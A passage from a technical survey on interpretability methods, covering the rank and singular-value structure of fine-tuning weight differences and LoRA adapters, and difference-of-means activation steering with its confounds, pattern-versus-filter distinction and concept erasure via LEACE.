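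Wu and colleagues also found that averaging or adding two such models lowered performance on school mathematics, whereas combining two supervised models improved it. They attribute the drop to the orthogonal updates, but orthogonality can't be the whole explanation, because Ilharco and colleagues successfully added supervised task vectors that were also nearly orthogonal. Those vectors were for different tasks, however.

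One could separate the concept from the training scheme by training four models, one with and one without the concept under each scheme, and subtracting only within a scheme. If the two differences pointed in similar directions, the scheme could not be the reason, because each subtraction would have cancelled it. Paul's experiment included the DPO half of this design for harmful answers, but not the control that used the original preferences.

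## Rank and concentration of a weight difference

The cosine between two task vectors treats each of them as one long list of numbers. Most of those numbers belong to weight matrices, which turn inputs into outputs. A task vector is always a single direction in the space of all weights, but it can change a matrix along a few input and output directions or thousands. Researchers try to determine how many by measuring the rank of the change.

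### Splitting a change into pieces

Singular value decomposition, which Gao and colleagues used as a filter, writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative. For an input x, the change in the output is

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each piece multiplies the input's component along its input direction v by σ, then adds that much of its output direction u to the output. The rank of ΔW is the number of pieces with σ above zero. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The k pieces with the largest σ form the rank-k matrix closest to ΔW, as measured by the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

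The decomposition is not unique. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a piece unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine which end of a direction means "more toxic". If two singular values are equal, rotating their two pairs of vectors together gives another equally valid decomposition. If the values are nearly equal, a little noise is enough to rotate the vectors.

### Measures that disagree

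Counting the non-zero singular values is rarely useful, since almost any trained matrix has full rank. Researchers therefore use measures that take the sizes of the singular values into account. For k equal singular values, the stable rank, the participation ratio and the effective rank all equal k, and the largest singular value's share of the energy is 1/k. If the singular values are instead 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22.

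- The energy share of the largest piece is its share of the squared size, σ₁²/Σσᵢ² = 16/22 = 72.7%.
- The stable rank is the reciprocal of that share, Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 22/16 = 1.375.
- The participation ratio is (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ = 484/274 = 1.77.
- The effective rank is exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values. Here the p's are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the result is 2^1.75 = 3.36.

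The table compares this matrix with two variations, one without the first piece and one with 1,000 extra pieces of size 0.1 that resemble low-level noise.

| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | First piece removed | 1,000 small pieces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 3 | 1,004 |
| Stable rank | 1.375 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 2.83 | 854 |
| Largest energy share | 72.7% | 66.7% | 50% |

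The effective rank is so much higher because it uses the singular values themselves, while the other measures use their squares. In the original matrix, the two smallest pieces account for 9% of the squared size but 25% of the sum of singular values. Applying the entropy formula to the squared sizes gives 2.28, so a paper needs to state which version it uses. With the noise added, the matrix can correctly be described as having about 2 directions or about 850, depending on the measure.

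Removing the first piece lowers the effective rank but raises the stable rank and the participation ratio, even though no new direction has appeared. The stable rank rises because it compares the total with the largest piece, which is now 2 instead of 4. Similarly, when a researcher removes the part that a task vector shares with others, the stable rank of the remainder may rise even though the remainder has fewer directions. A residual rank therefore means little without the size of the remainder, which in this example is 27% of the original squared size.

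### Why researchers expected low rank

The expectation goes back to a measure called intrinsic dimension. To find it, one picks d random directions in the space of all weights and trains only the d numbers that set how far to move along each. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance, such as 90% of what full training achieves. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues measured it for language model fine-tuning in 2020 and found that surprisingly few numbers were enough. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), this led the inventors of LoRA to suppose in 2021 that good low-rank updates exist.

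The inference is weaker than it seems, because intrinsic dimension and matrix rank differ. Adding the same number to every diagonal entry of a matrix takes one trainable number, yet the change has full rank. Conversely, a rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 free numbers. LoRA's success shows that a low-rank solution often exists, but not that full fine-tuning finds one.

### New directions in LoRA models

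Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning by decomposing the whole weight matrix before and after, rather than the difference. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold. The original singular vectors span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of many of them. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would easily qualify, because its largest cosine with any of the original vectors would be only about 0.06.

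In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA fine-tuning at ranks up to 256 put intruders among the ten leading singular vectors. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, and instead made small adjustments to the existing leading vectors. LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics behaved like full fine-tuning when α, a setting that scales the update, was twice the rank. With α fixed at 8, models of every rank had intruders.

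An intruder is easy to produce by adding a rank-one matrix with random directions to a weight matrix. If the added matrix is larger than the largest existing piece, it will appear near the top of the decomposition. LoRA does something similar by squeezing the whole update into a few pieces. The product BA strengthens the effect, because multiplying two matrices tends to exaggerate the differences between their singular values. Shuttleworth and colleagues found far fewer intruders when they gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B.

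They then tested whether intruders cause forgetting, which they measured as the rise in the model's error on its pre-training data. In each weight matrix they multiplied the largest intruder by a factor λ. The table gives the resulting percentage changes in task accuracy and in forgetting:

| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ = 0.7: accuracy | λ = 0.7: forgetting | λ = 0.3: accuracy | λ = 0.3: forgetting |
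|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |

Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size increased forgetting, so the effect doesn't come from shrinking any large component. However, moving a model back towards its pre-trained weights should generally reduce forgetting, so a more demanding control would shrink the entire LoRA update by the same total amount. The rows for ranks 1 and 16 also show that the intruder can contribute much of the task performance, as expected when the update has few other components.

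Despite its intruders, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at the same task accuracy, although high learning rates reversed this. When RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruders, and LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. The effective rank of the updates didn't explain these differences.

A few strong, new-looking directions in an adapter may be due to the adapter's format, and full fine-tuning on the same data might leave none. Paul's classifier of adapters, which used the spread of their singular values, may similarly have picked up training methods.

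### What the singular vectors of a difference mean

Antonio Gargiulo and colleagues call the singular vectors of ΔW task singular vectors, and use them to merge several fine-tuned models into one with less interference between tasks. The decomposition shows where two changes interfere. If task 1's change is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and task 2's is σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, then on an input along v₁ the second change adds σ₂(v₂·v₁)u₂ to the output. This term is zero when v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal. The merging method keeps the leading singular vectors of each task and makes the sets from different tasks more nearly orthogonal before combining them.

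*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these vectors also have recognisable meanings. It uses CLIP, which represents pictures and words in one space, so a direction in the picture network can be compared with the vectors for words. For each attention head, the method decomposes the value-output matrix, the OV matrix of the concept lens, and describes each output direction as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. The algorithm picks concepts one at a time, favouring those that match the part of the direction not yet explained and that resemble the concepts already chosen.

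They fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, and applied the method to the difference between the fine-tuned and original weight matrices. A language model judged most of the task singular vectors relevant to the training data, both for full fine-tuning and for LoRA. Vectors from the flower model matched phrases such as "alpine flowers", and those from the pet model matched phrases such as "english bulldog". The percentages would be more informative with a baseline, such as how many of the flower model's vectors the judge would call relevant to birds. The algorithm also favors concepts that resemble each other, so its descriptions may look more coherent than the vectors are.

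The evidence that such descriptions are meaningful is better for the original, pre-trained matrices. Gentile and colleagues deleted the pieces whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, then tested the model on images of birds against the wrong background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas deleting the same number of random pieces lowered it to 45.1%.

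They also report that the original singular vectors in each head stayed very stable under fine-tuning, including LoRA. This seems to conflict with the finding of intruder dimensions, but the two results may both be right. The stability result uses one similarity score per head, which a single new direction among 64 might barely change. The two results also come from different models and matrices.

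### A universal subspace?

*From Weights to Concepts* finds different task singular vectors for flowers and dogs. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that, for a given architecture, all such weight changes lie mostly in the same small set of directions. The study covers more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 image classifiers and 50 versions of LLaMA-8B. Kaushik and colleagues stack the corresponding matrices from all the models, subtract an average, and decompose the result. A few directions account for most of the variation, many fewer than if each model had its own.

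How surprising this is depends on which average they subtract. In the simplest version of their procedure, the average is a single column, taken over all the columns of all the models. Subtracting it leaves most of each weight matrix in place. If the models were fine-tuned from one base, each matrix still contains nearly the whole base matrix, and the "shared subspace" may just be the base's leading directions. The term s in the additive model hasn't cancelled, but it would if they subtracted the average matrix instead.

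The objection doesn't apply to the LoRA adapters, which contain no base weights and are the most relevant evidence for weight differences. But the adapters could still share much besides a universal geometry, such as the effects of learning to answer in a fixed format. Models trained from scratch with different initial weights would be a stronger test, and Kaushik and colleagues include some, such as a ResNet-50 image classifier.

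The paper's theorem bounds the error in estimating the leading shared directions from T tasks. The bound is the sum of a term that falls like 1/√T and a term for how imperfectly each model learned its task. The theorem doesn't imply that those few directions contain most of the variation, and the paper states that the theory does not prove universality.

A shared subspace is compatible with the nearly orthogonal task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues. For example, the changes uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ write to the same output direction u, but the cosine between them is zero if v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal. If the hypothesis is true, it would be harder to attribute a leading direction to any one concept, since other tasks would use that direction too, but different tasks could still change the model in different ways.

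### What a few directions can do

Rather than measure the rank of a finished update, one can force the rank to be tiny and see how much the model still learns. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did this in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once by full fine-tuning and once with a LoRA of rank one. The rank-one version trained less than 0.03% as many numbers as the model has weights. The published scores correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

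| Benchmark | Questions | Original model | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tune | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 500 | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the gaps between the last two models are small (two questions on GPQA-Diamond). Still, the rank-one LoRA clearly learned most of what the full fine-tune learned from this dataset. Ward and colleagues point out that a model may learn things from a larger dataset that it wouldn't learn from this one.

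The rank-one LoRA has one piece in each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. Each of these 448 pieces has its own input and output direction, so "rank one" does not mean that reasoning is one direction. For every token, each piece computes one number, the amount of its input direction in the activation. Ward and colleagues collected the texts that made these numbers large and used a language model to identify what they had in common. The language model classified 22% of the pieces as having a single clear meaning, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables, which is about the same share as for ordinary neurons. Attempts to steer the model with individual directions were inconclusive. The researchers needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see much effect, and at that strength the model kept backtracking.

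Image adapters provide a different kind of test. People often share LoRAs that make an image generator draw a particular person or character, and don't always say whom. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, try to recover the subject from the adapter. At each place where text enters the network, they take the k leading input directions of the weight change and search for prompts that align with all of them. They then generate pictures from the most promising prompts and keep one whose pictures are consistent and unlike the base model's. The score is the average cosine distance between these pictures and reference pictures of the true subject, so lower is better:

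| Directions used at each place | Distance |
|---|---|
| Largest one | 0.128 |
| Largest two | 0.114 |
| Largest four | 0.127 |
| Two random | 0.334 |
| Smallest two | 0.398 |

The contrast between the largest directions and random ones is the important result. The best of four competing methods that also used no information about the subject scored 0.383. The slight advantage of two directions over one or four may be due to the search. The method multiplies a prompt's squared alignments with all k directions, so as k grows it increasingly penalises a prompt that aligns poorly with one of them.

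The search also succeeded partly because the names were readable. Many adapters learn to associate their subject with its name, and the search often found pieces of that name. The average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252 for matched adapters trained with meaningless strings instead.

They also trained adapters to defeat the method by flattening the singular values, which reduced the measure of concentration by 90%. The distance rose only from 0.112 to 0.162, and the search missed the subject in only 4% of the attacked adapters that could still draw it. The leading directions were evidently still informative when their singular values were barely larger than the rest, so strong concentration isn't needed to find a concept this way.

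### Does a larger piece matter more?

The largest piece does not necessarily matter most. A piece contributes σ(v·x) to a layer's output, so its contribution depends on the input x as well as on σ. A piece of size 4 contributes 0.4 if v·x is 0.1, while a piece of size 1 contributes 0.9 if v·x is 0.9. The effect on the model's output also depends on how later layers respond to u.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReGRA* by splitting rank-16 LoRA updates into 16 pieces. Removing the largest piece lowered accuracy the most in all three tests, by 3.97 points on each of two programming benchmarks with Llama-3-8B and by 8.03 points on mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base. Most of the other pieces mattered much less, and removing some of them slightly improved the score. In a separate experiment, keeping only the three largest pieces worked better than keeping all 16.

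Size therefore predicts which piece matters most, at least here, but it is a poor guide to the rest. Li and colleagues also trained a second update, of rank 8, on top of a first one to learn what the first had missed, and added its pieces to the model one at a time. On mathematics, the third-largest piece raised average accuracy by 2.91 points, more than twice the 1.27 points from all eight together. The fourth and sixth raised it slightly, and the other five, including the largest two, lowered it slightly. On the harder programming benchmark, seven of the eight pieces helped by 0.79 to 1.85 points, and the sixth made no difference.

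These smaller effects are uncertain because the programming benchmark has 378 problems, so 0.79 points is three problems, and the researchers ran each version once. The two kinds of test also measure different things, and neither alone shows how important a piece is. If two pieces do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, though each would help if it were the only one present.

### What rank can't locate

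A measured rank first has to be compared with the maximum the training method allows. For a LoRA of rank r, no measure in the table above can exceed r, whatever the model learned. Subtracting one rank-r adapter from another raises the limit to 2r, because B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ can each contribute up to r directions to the difference. If the two adapters have nearly the same matrix A, as they may when they start from the same seed, the difference is close to (B₁ − B₂)A and its rank is again at most about r. Changing the seed could therefore double the apparent number of directions in a contrast even when the concept stays the same.

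Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so judging how concentrated its weight change is requires a comparison with random noise. If an n by n change has independent random entries of typical size s, its singular values range from about 0 to 2s√n, and their squares add up to about n²s². The stable rank is therefore about n/4. For a width of 4,096, the stable rank is about 1,024, and the largest singular component holds about 0.1% of the squared size. A trained update of that width with a stable rank of 20 is far more concentrated than noise.

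Suppose that a rank-one signal of size θs√n is hidden in the noise. By a standard result on large random matrices, if θ is below 1, the signal does not visibly change the singular values, and the leading singular vectors are practically unrelated to it. If θ is above 1, the squared cosine between the leading output direction and the true one is 1 − 1/θ². With θ = 2 this is 0.75, although the signal accounts for only about 0.1% of the total squared size. A small share of the squared size is therefore no reason to dismiss a direction that stands out from the noise.

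Real training noise is more structured than this. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, Σgₜxₜᵀ, where xₜ is the input to the matrix and gₜ is the gradient at its output. If all the inputs contain the same large component m, the sum includes (Σgₜ)mᵀ, a rank-one matrix that may well be the largest piece. Its input direction reflects what the training texts have in common and isn't specific to the concept. A comparison with random numbers can't reveal this problem, so a better baseline is a second fine-tune with the same settings on neutral text, or on the same text with shuffled labels. If the same leading piece appears there, it probably doesn't represent the concept.

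Concentration within a matrix is different from localisation in a part of the network. A change confined to one layer can use every direction in it, while a change with a single rank-one component per matrix can span every layer, like the rank-one LoRA for reasoning. Ward and colleagues had to switch off parts of that LoRA to find out which ones mattered. Layers 44 to 46 and layer 62 had the largest effect on the model's predictions. The model still beat the original without the components in the attention matrices, but did badly on all three benchmarks without those in the other matrices, even though all the components had the same rank.

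## The difference of means between two sets of activations

A weight difference compares two models, whereas a difference of means compares two sets of texts in one model. If the texts with the concept give the activations x₁⁺, …, xₙ⁺ and those without it give x₁⁻, …, xₘ⁻, the difference of means is

Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ = (1/n)Σxᵢ⁺ − (1/m)Σxⱼ⁻.

Computing the difference of means takes no training, only one pass of the model over each text. But someone still has to choose the texts, the layer, the token position and the scale.

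### The recipe

The texts usually come in contrast pairs. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which gives a language model tools for studying activations, instructs it to write pairs of sentences that are identical except for the token that carries the concept. With equally many texts on both sides, the average of the pair differences is exactly the difference of the averages:

(1/n)Σ(xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) = μ₊ − μ₋.

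Pairing the examples differently would give the same vector. Pairing helps only because it gives both sets the same mix of everything except the concept. A few pairs can be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 to find a direction that separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use.

Researchers often use a layer about halfway up the network. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Researchers also often read the activation at the last token of the prompt, because each token in these models has access only to the text before it, so only the last one can draw on the whole prompt. In one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, however, the direction read at the last token performed near chance in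 all but the first few layers. Xenos and colleagues average over all the tokens of the prompt instead.

The scale matters because residual streams get longer or shorter from layer to layer and differ between models. A vector of length 5 is a small push against an activation of length 100 and a huge one against an activation of length 5. Xenos and colleagues therefore add

α|h|·Δ/|Δ|

to each activation h, so that α is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length.

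### From image classifiers to persona vectors

Concept directions in activations became popular through image classifiers. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. To get a vector for "striped", they collected pictures of stripes and random other pictures, trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They could then measure whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". A difference of means uses the same kind of data but generally gives a different direction.

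In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced the classifier with a single subtraction in language models. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, their activation addition takes the difference in activations between one pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Later that year, Nina Rimsky and colleagues proposed contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs and adds the result at every position while the model writes. Their typical pair is two copies of a multiple-choice question, one followed by the answer "(A)" and the other by "(B)", only one of which shows the behaviour. They read the activation at the answer letter.

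Persona Vectors, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), automates the choice of texts. The user supplies only the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and a language model writes system prompts that encourage or discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions with both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations over the two sets of answers. This is convenient but gives the user less control over the contrast. The answers differ in whatever the model associates with the trait, and nobody has matched them for tone, length or subject.

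### What the difference contains

In the additive model, with one term for each property of a text, an activation is

h = m + p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + noise,

where m is the shared part, each p measures a property and each d is the direction in which that property moves the activation. Subtracting the averages gives

Δ = (p̄₁⁺ − p̄₁⁻)d₁ + (p̄₂⁺ − p̄₂⁻)d₂ + … + noise,

where the bars stand for averages. The difference of means contains the concept and every other property that differs on average between the sets, in proportion to how much it differs. The labels play no part beyond deciding which text goes into which set.

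Suppose someone estimates a politeness direction from polite and rude emails. Politeness moves the activation by 2 along (1, 0). The polite emails are also longer, averaging 60 words instead of 40, and every ten words move the activation by 0.75 along (0, 1). The difference of means is then (2, 1.5). Its cosine with the politeness direction is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and email length accounts for 36% of its squared norm. Collecting more such emails would not change these figures.

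Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced such a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built a second training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic made up 72% of their squared length. The steering score, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and recovered to 0.583 when the researchers projected out the topic direction. The vectors still contained the concept, but because their total length was fixed, the topic reduced the push toward the concept by about half.

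Confounds in real contrast pairs are harder to identify. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) used 290 multiple-choice pairs about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people change it. One question asks whether the model consents to serving paying users better than free ones. The paper warns that the vectors may include features related to computer science and language models. In the additive model, though, this subject matter should cancel, since both copies of each question contain it. An interaction between the subject matter and corrigibility can remain, so the direction may represent an AI accepting changes to itself rather than accepting correction in general.

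A property can still affect steering after it has been balanced across the two sets. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised the answer letters so that "A" was the positive answer half the time, which should cancel any preference for a letter. In some datasets, the effect of steering still depended heavily on which letter stood for the positive answer. The letter may affect how the model responds to the vector, even if the vector contains no letter direction.

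### Removing a confound

The simplest remedy is to match the two sets on length. If the polite and rude emails both average 50 words, the length term vanishes and the difference is (2, 0). But equal averages are enough only if the activation changes linearly with length. If the activation barely changes after the first 50 words, a set of 50-word emails and a set with equal numbers of 20-word and 80-word emails will still have different mean activations. Matching the whole distribution of lengths is safer. When a dataset has several answers to the same question, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts the answers within each question before averaging, which reduces the influence of the questions' content.

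Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, match even more closely, by drawing both sets from a single piece of text. They let a model reason step by step about a question and save its activation at every token. Then they insert each activation into a fresh run in which the model must answer at once. If the answer comes out right, the activation counts as "recovering", and otherwise as "failed". For each question they subtract half of the failed mean from the recovering mean and turn the activation at the end of the direct prompt to point that way, keeping its length. Averaged over 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

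| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% |
| Turned towards the failed mean | 9% |
| Turned towards the recovering mean | 80% |
| Recovering mean minus half the failed mean | 85% |
| Average of these directions over each task | 46% |

Mehrafarin and Konstas call them task-solving directions, but matching can't remove one confound. They need the correct answer to label the activations, and they test each direction on the question it came from. The recovering activations for a question may therefore share its answer more than any ability to solve the task. The last row supports this reading, because averaging over a task cancels whatever is specific to single questions, and the entire benefit disappears. However, the model still wrote out short calculations for questions that required them, so the directions don't simply make it output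 a stored answer. The subtraction itself contributed 5 of the 39 points gained.

For concepts without an obvious opposite, one can subtract a neutral baseline, such as the 152 neutral words of *Steering Awareness*. Mean-centring, which Ole Jorgensen and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the average activation over a broad collection of texts. Xenos and colleagues use the average μ_G of the means of all C concepts in their dataset, including the target's own mean μ_t. This is still a difference of means, because

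μ_t − μ_G = [(C − 1)/C]·(μ_t − average of the other means).

Mean-centring changes only the comparison set, which becomes a broad baseline. This keeps the oddities of a single comparison set out of the vector, but it can't help when the target texts are skewed. The vectors that picked up the planted topic, for example, were mean-centred.

If one knows the confound, one can measure its direction separately and project it out. In the email example, comparing long and short emails of equal politeness gives (0, 1), and projecting this out of (2, 1.5) leaves (2, 0). This works because the two directions are orthogonal. Suppose instead that length moves activations along (0.6, 0.8). The difference of means is then (2, 0) + 1.5·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2), whose cosine with politeness is 0.92. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose cosine with politeness is 0.8, because the projection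 also removes the part of politeness that lies along the length direction. Subtracting the estimated contribution of length, 1.5·(0.6, 0.8), would recover (2, 0). Projection is the better choice only if the aim is a vector with no component along length.

Xenos and colleagues' own method needs no topic labels. It finds directions, usually several, along which the target concept's activations vary a lot and those of other concepts vary little. It then keeps only the part of the difference of means that lies in the subspace these directions span. With the planted topic, its vectors had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. In the full benchmark, the same filter raised the score of the plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models. It can only remove a confound that also varies among the other concepts, as topic does. If all the target texts, and no others,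 ended in an exclamation mark, the method could not separate the punctuation from the concept.

### Patterns and filters

Even with perfectly clean data, "the direction of a concept" can mean either the direction in which activations move when the concept changes or the direction along which to measure activations to detect the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference for brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a signal originates, while someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only needs to read the signal accurately. A linear classifier trained for the second purpose can put large weights on sensors that record nothing but noise, because those sensors help cancel the noise in others.

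Haufe and colleagues call the direction of movement a pattern and the direction for reading a filter. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the distinction to neural networks. For two equally large groups, the pattern is the difference of means Δ, whatever the noise looks like. The best linear filter in the least-squares sense is proportional to

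Σ⁻¹Δ,

where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The pattern and the filter are sure to coincide only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

Take two coordinates whose noise has the covariance

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]],

and let the concept move only the first coordinate, so that Δ = (1, 0). The filter is proportional to (1, −0.8), and its cosine with the pattern is 1/√1.64 = 0.78. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, but its noise is mostly the same as that of the first. Subtracting 0.8 of it therefore cancels much of the noise. Along the pattern, the group means are 1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When one computes x − 0.8y instead, the means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.6. If the noise is normally distributed, the pattern classifies 69%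 of cases correctly and the filter 80%.

*Selective Steering* describes the difference of means as the direction that maximally separates the two classes. This is true only if separation is measured as the distance between the two averages. The filter is better for telling individual activations apart.

But the filter is the wrong direction to remove. Projecting (1, −0.8) out of the activations leaves the two means 0.62 apart, and a new classifier could still get 59% right. Projecting out the pattern leaves only the second coordinate, which no linear classifier can use to distinguish the two sets.

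Fel and colleagues compared such directions on pictures of birds. In their training set, every landbird appears in front of land and every waterbird in front of water, so a classifier can succeed by looking only at the background. To discourage this, they penalised the classifier for relying on a background direction v, which they chose to maximise

R²(v)·V(v)^γ.

Here R² measures how well the activation's component along v predicts the background, and V measures how much that component varies. Setting γ = 0 gives the filter, γ = 1 gives the difference of means, and a very large γ gives the direction of greatest variation, whatever its cause.

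With the filter, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, then stayed level between 1 and 2. Fel and colleagues suggest that the filter picks out coordinates where the activation varies little, so the classifier can still use the background through the other coordinates. Setting γ to 1.5 made the non-linear classifier 1.5 points more accurate than the difference of means did, but the difference of means is the simplest to compute.

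Their test on language models is less decisive. They trained a model away from harmful answers using either a difference of means computed in a frozen copy of the model or classifiers that they kept updating during training. The difference of means led to less harm at the same level of usefulness, but this could be due to the freezing rather than the direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas also cite Haufe and colleagues as their reason for using means instead of classifier weights.

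### Arguments from theory

Nora Belrose gave a worst-case argument for the difference of means, Δ, in 2023. Suppose some later part of the network detects the concept with a linear score w·h, where h is the activation and w is unknown. We assume only that the score predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Its average must then be higher on the positive set, so w·Δ > 0, and moving the activation along Δ raises the score.

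No other direction has this guarantee. Let u be a unit vector that points anywhere else, and write Δ̂ for Δ scaled to length 1. Consider the reader w = Δ̂ − u. Since

w·Δ̂ = 1 − u·Δ̂ > 0 and w·u = u·Δ̂ − 1 < 0,

this reader also does better than a constant guess (if we scale it down enough), but moving along u lowers its score. Only the difference of means moves every informative linear reader the right way.

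The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, not its size. It also applies to scores that measure the wrong property. In the emails, a score that measures only text length predicts politeness better than a constant does, so a direction chosen by this argument raises that score too. The guarantee is therefore a reason to use the difference of means on data that have already been cleaned by other means.

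Belrose and colleagues used related mathematics in LEACE (2023), a method for erasing a concept. By the same reasoning, a linear classifier can only beat a constant guess if the means of the two groups differ. To erase all linear information, it is therefore enough to make the means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two groups, the edit is

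h′ = h − [g·(h − μ)]Δ, with g = Σ⁻¹Δ/(Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ),

where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of all the activations together. The filter g measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and the edit removes that amount along the pattern Δ.

In the example with two coordinates, g = (1, −0.8). Measured from the overall mean, LEACE turns (x, y) into (0.8y, y), while projecting out the pattern turns it into (0, y). Both remove the difference between the means, but LEACE keeps the part of x that can be predicted from y, which has nothing to do with the concept. Its average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for the projection.

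Neither edit removes non-linear information. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of an image network during training. A newly trained linear classifier could then hardly detect the background (AUC 0.59), but a non-linear one still could (AUC above 0.98), and two layers later linear classifiers could detect it again. The two groups had the same mean, but their activations still varied in different directions, and later layers could make that difference linear again.

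Kiho Park and colleagues approached the problem from the model's output. A language model's final layer scores each word as h·γ, where h is the activation and γ is the word's output vector. Let g be the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king". Adding a vector v to h raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by v·g. Let f be the corresponding difference for an unrelated concept, such as whether the text is in English or French. The change v·f should be zero, but choosing v = g doesn't ensure this, because g and f need not be orthogonal.

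Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product,

⟨g, f⟩ = g·C⁻¹f,

where C is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. If concepts that can vary freely of each other are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, they are orthogonal under this product, and adding C⁻¹g changes one without affecting the other. With the same numbers as before, let C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], g = (1, 0) and f = (0.8, 1). The ordinary cosine between g and f is 0.62, but their causal inner product is zero. Adding g would change f's score by 0.8, whereas (1, −0.8), which is proportional to C⁻¹g, leaves it alone.

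According to Ostermann and colleagues' summary of the result, the causal inner product connects directions between words, which relate to probing, with directions between contexts, which relate to steering. A difference of means over matched prompts is a difference between contexts, so in theory it can be added directly, without multiplying by C⁻¹. The theory also implies that the ordinary cosine between two concept directions may be a poor measure of whether the concepts are related.

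### Detecting a concept and steering with it

In AxBench (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared the difference of means with several alternatives on a large set of concepts, testing detection and steering separately. One alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Fel and colleagues point out that every entry has a filter in the encoder, which determines how active the entry is, and a pattern in the decoder, which determines what the entry adds to the activation.

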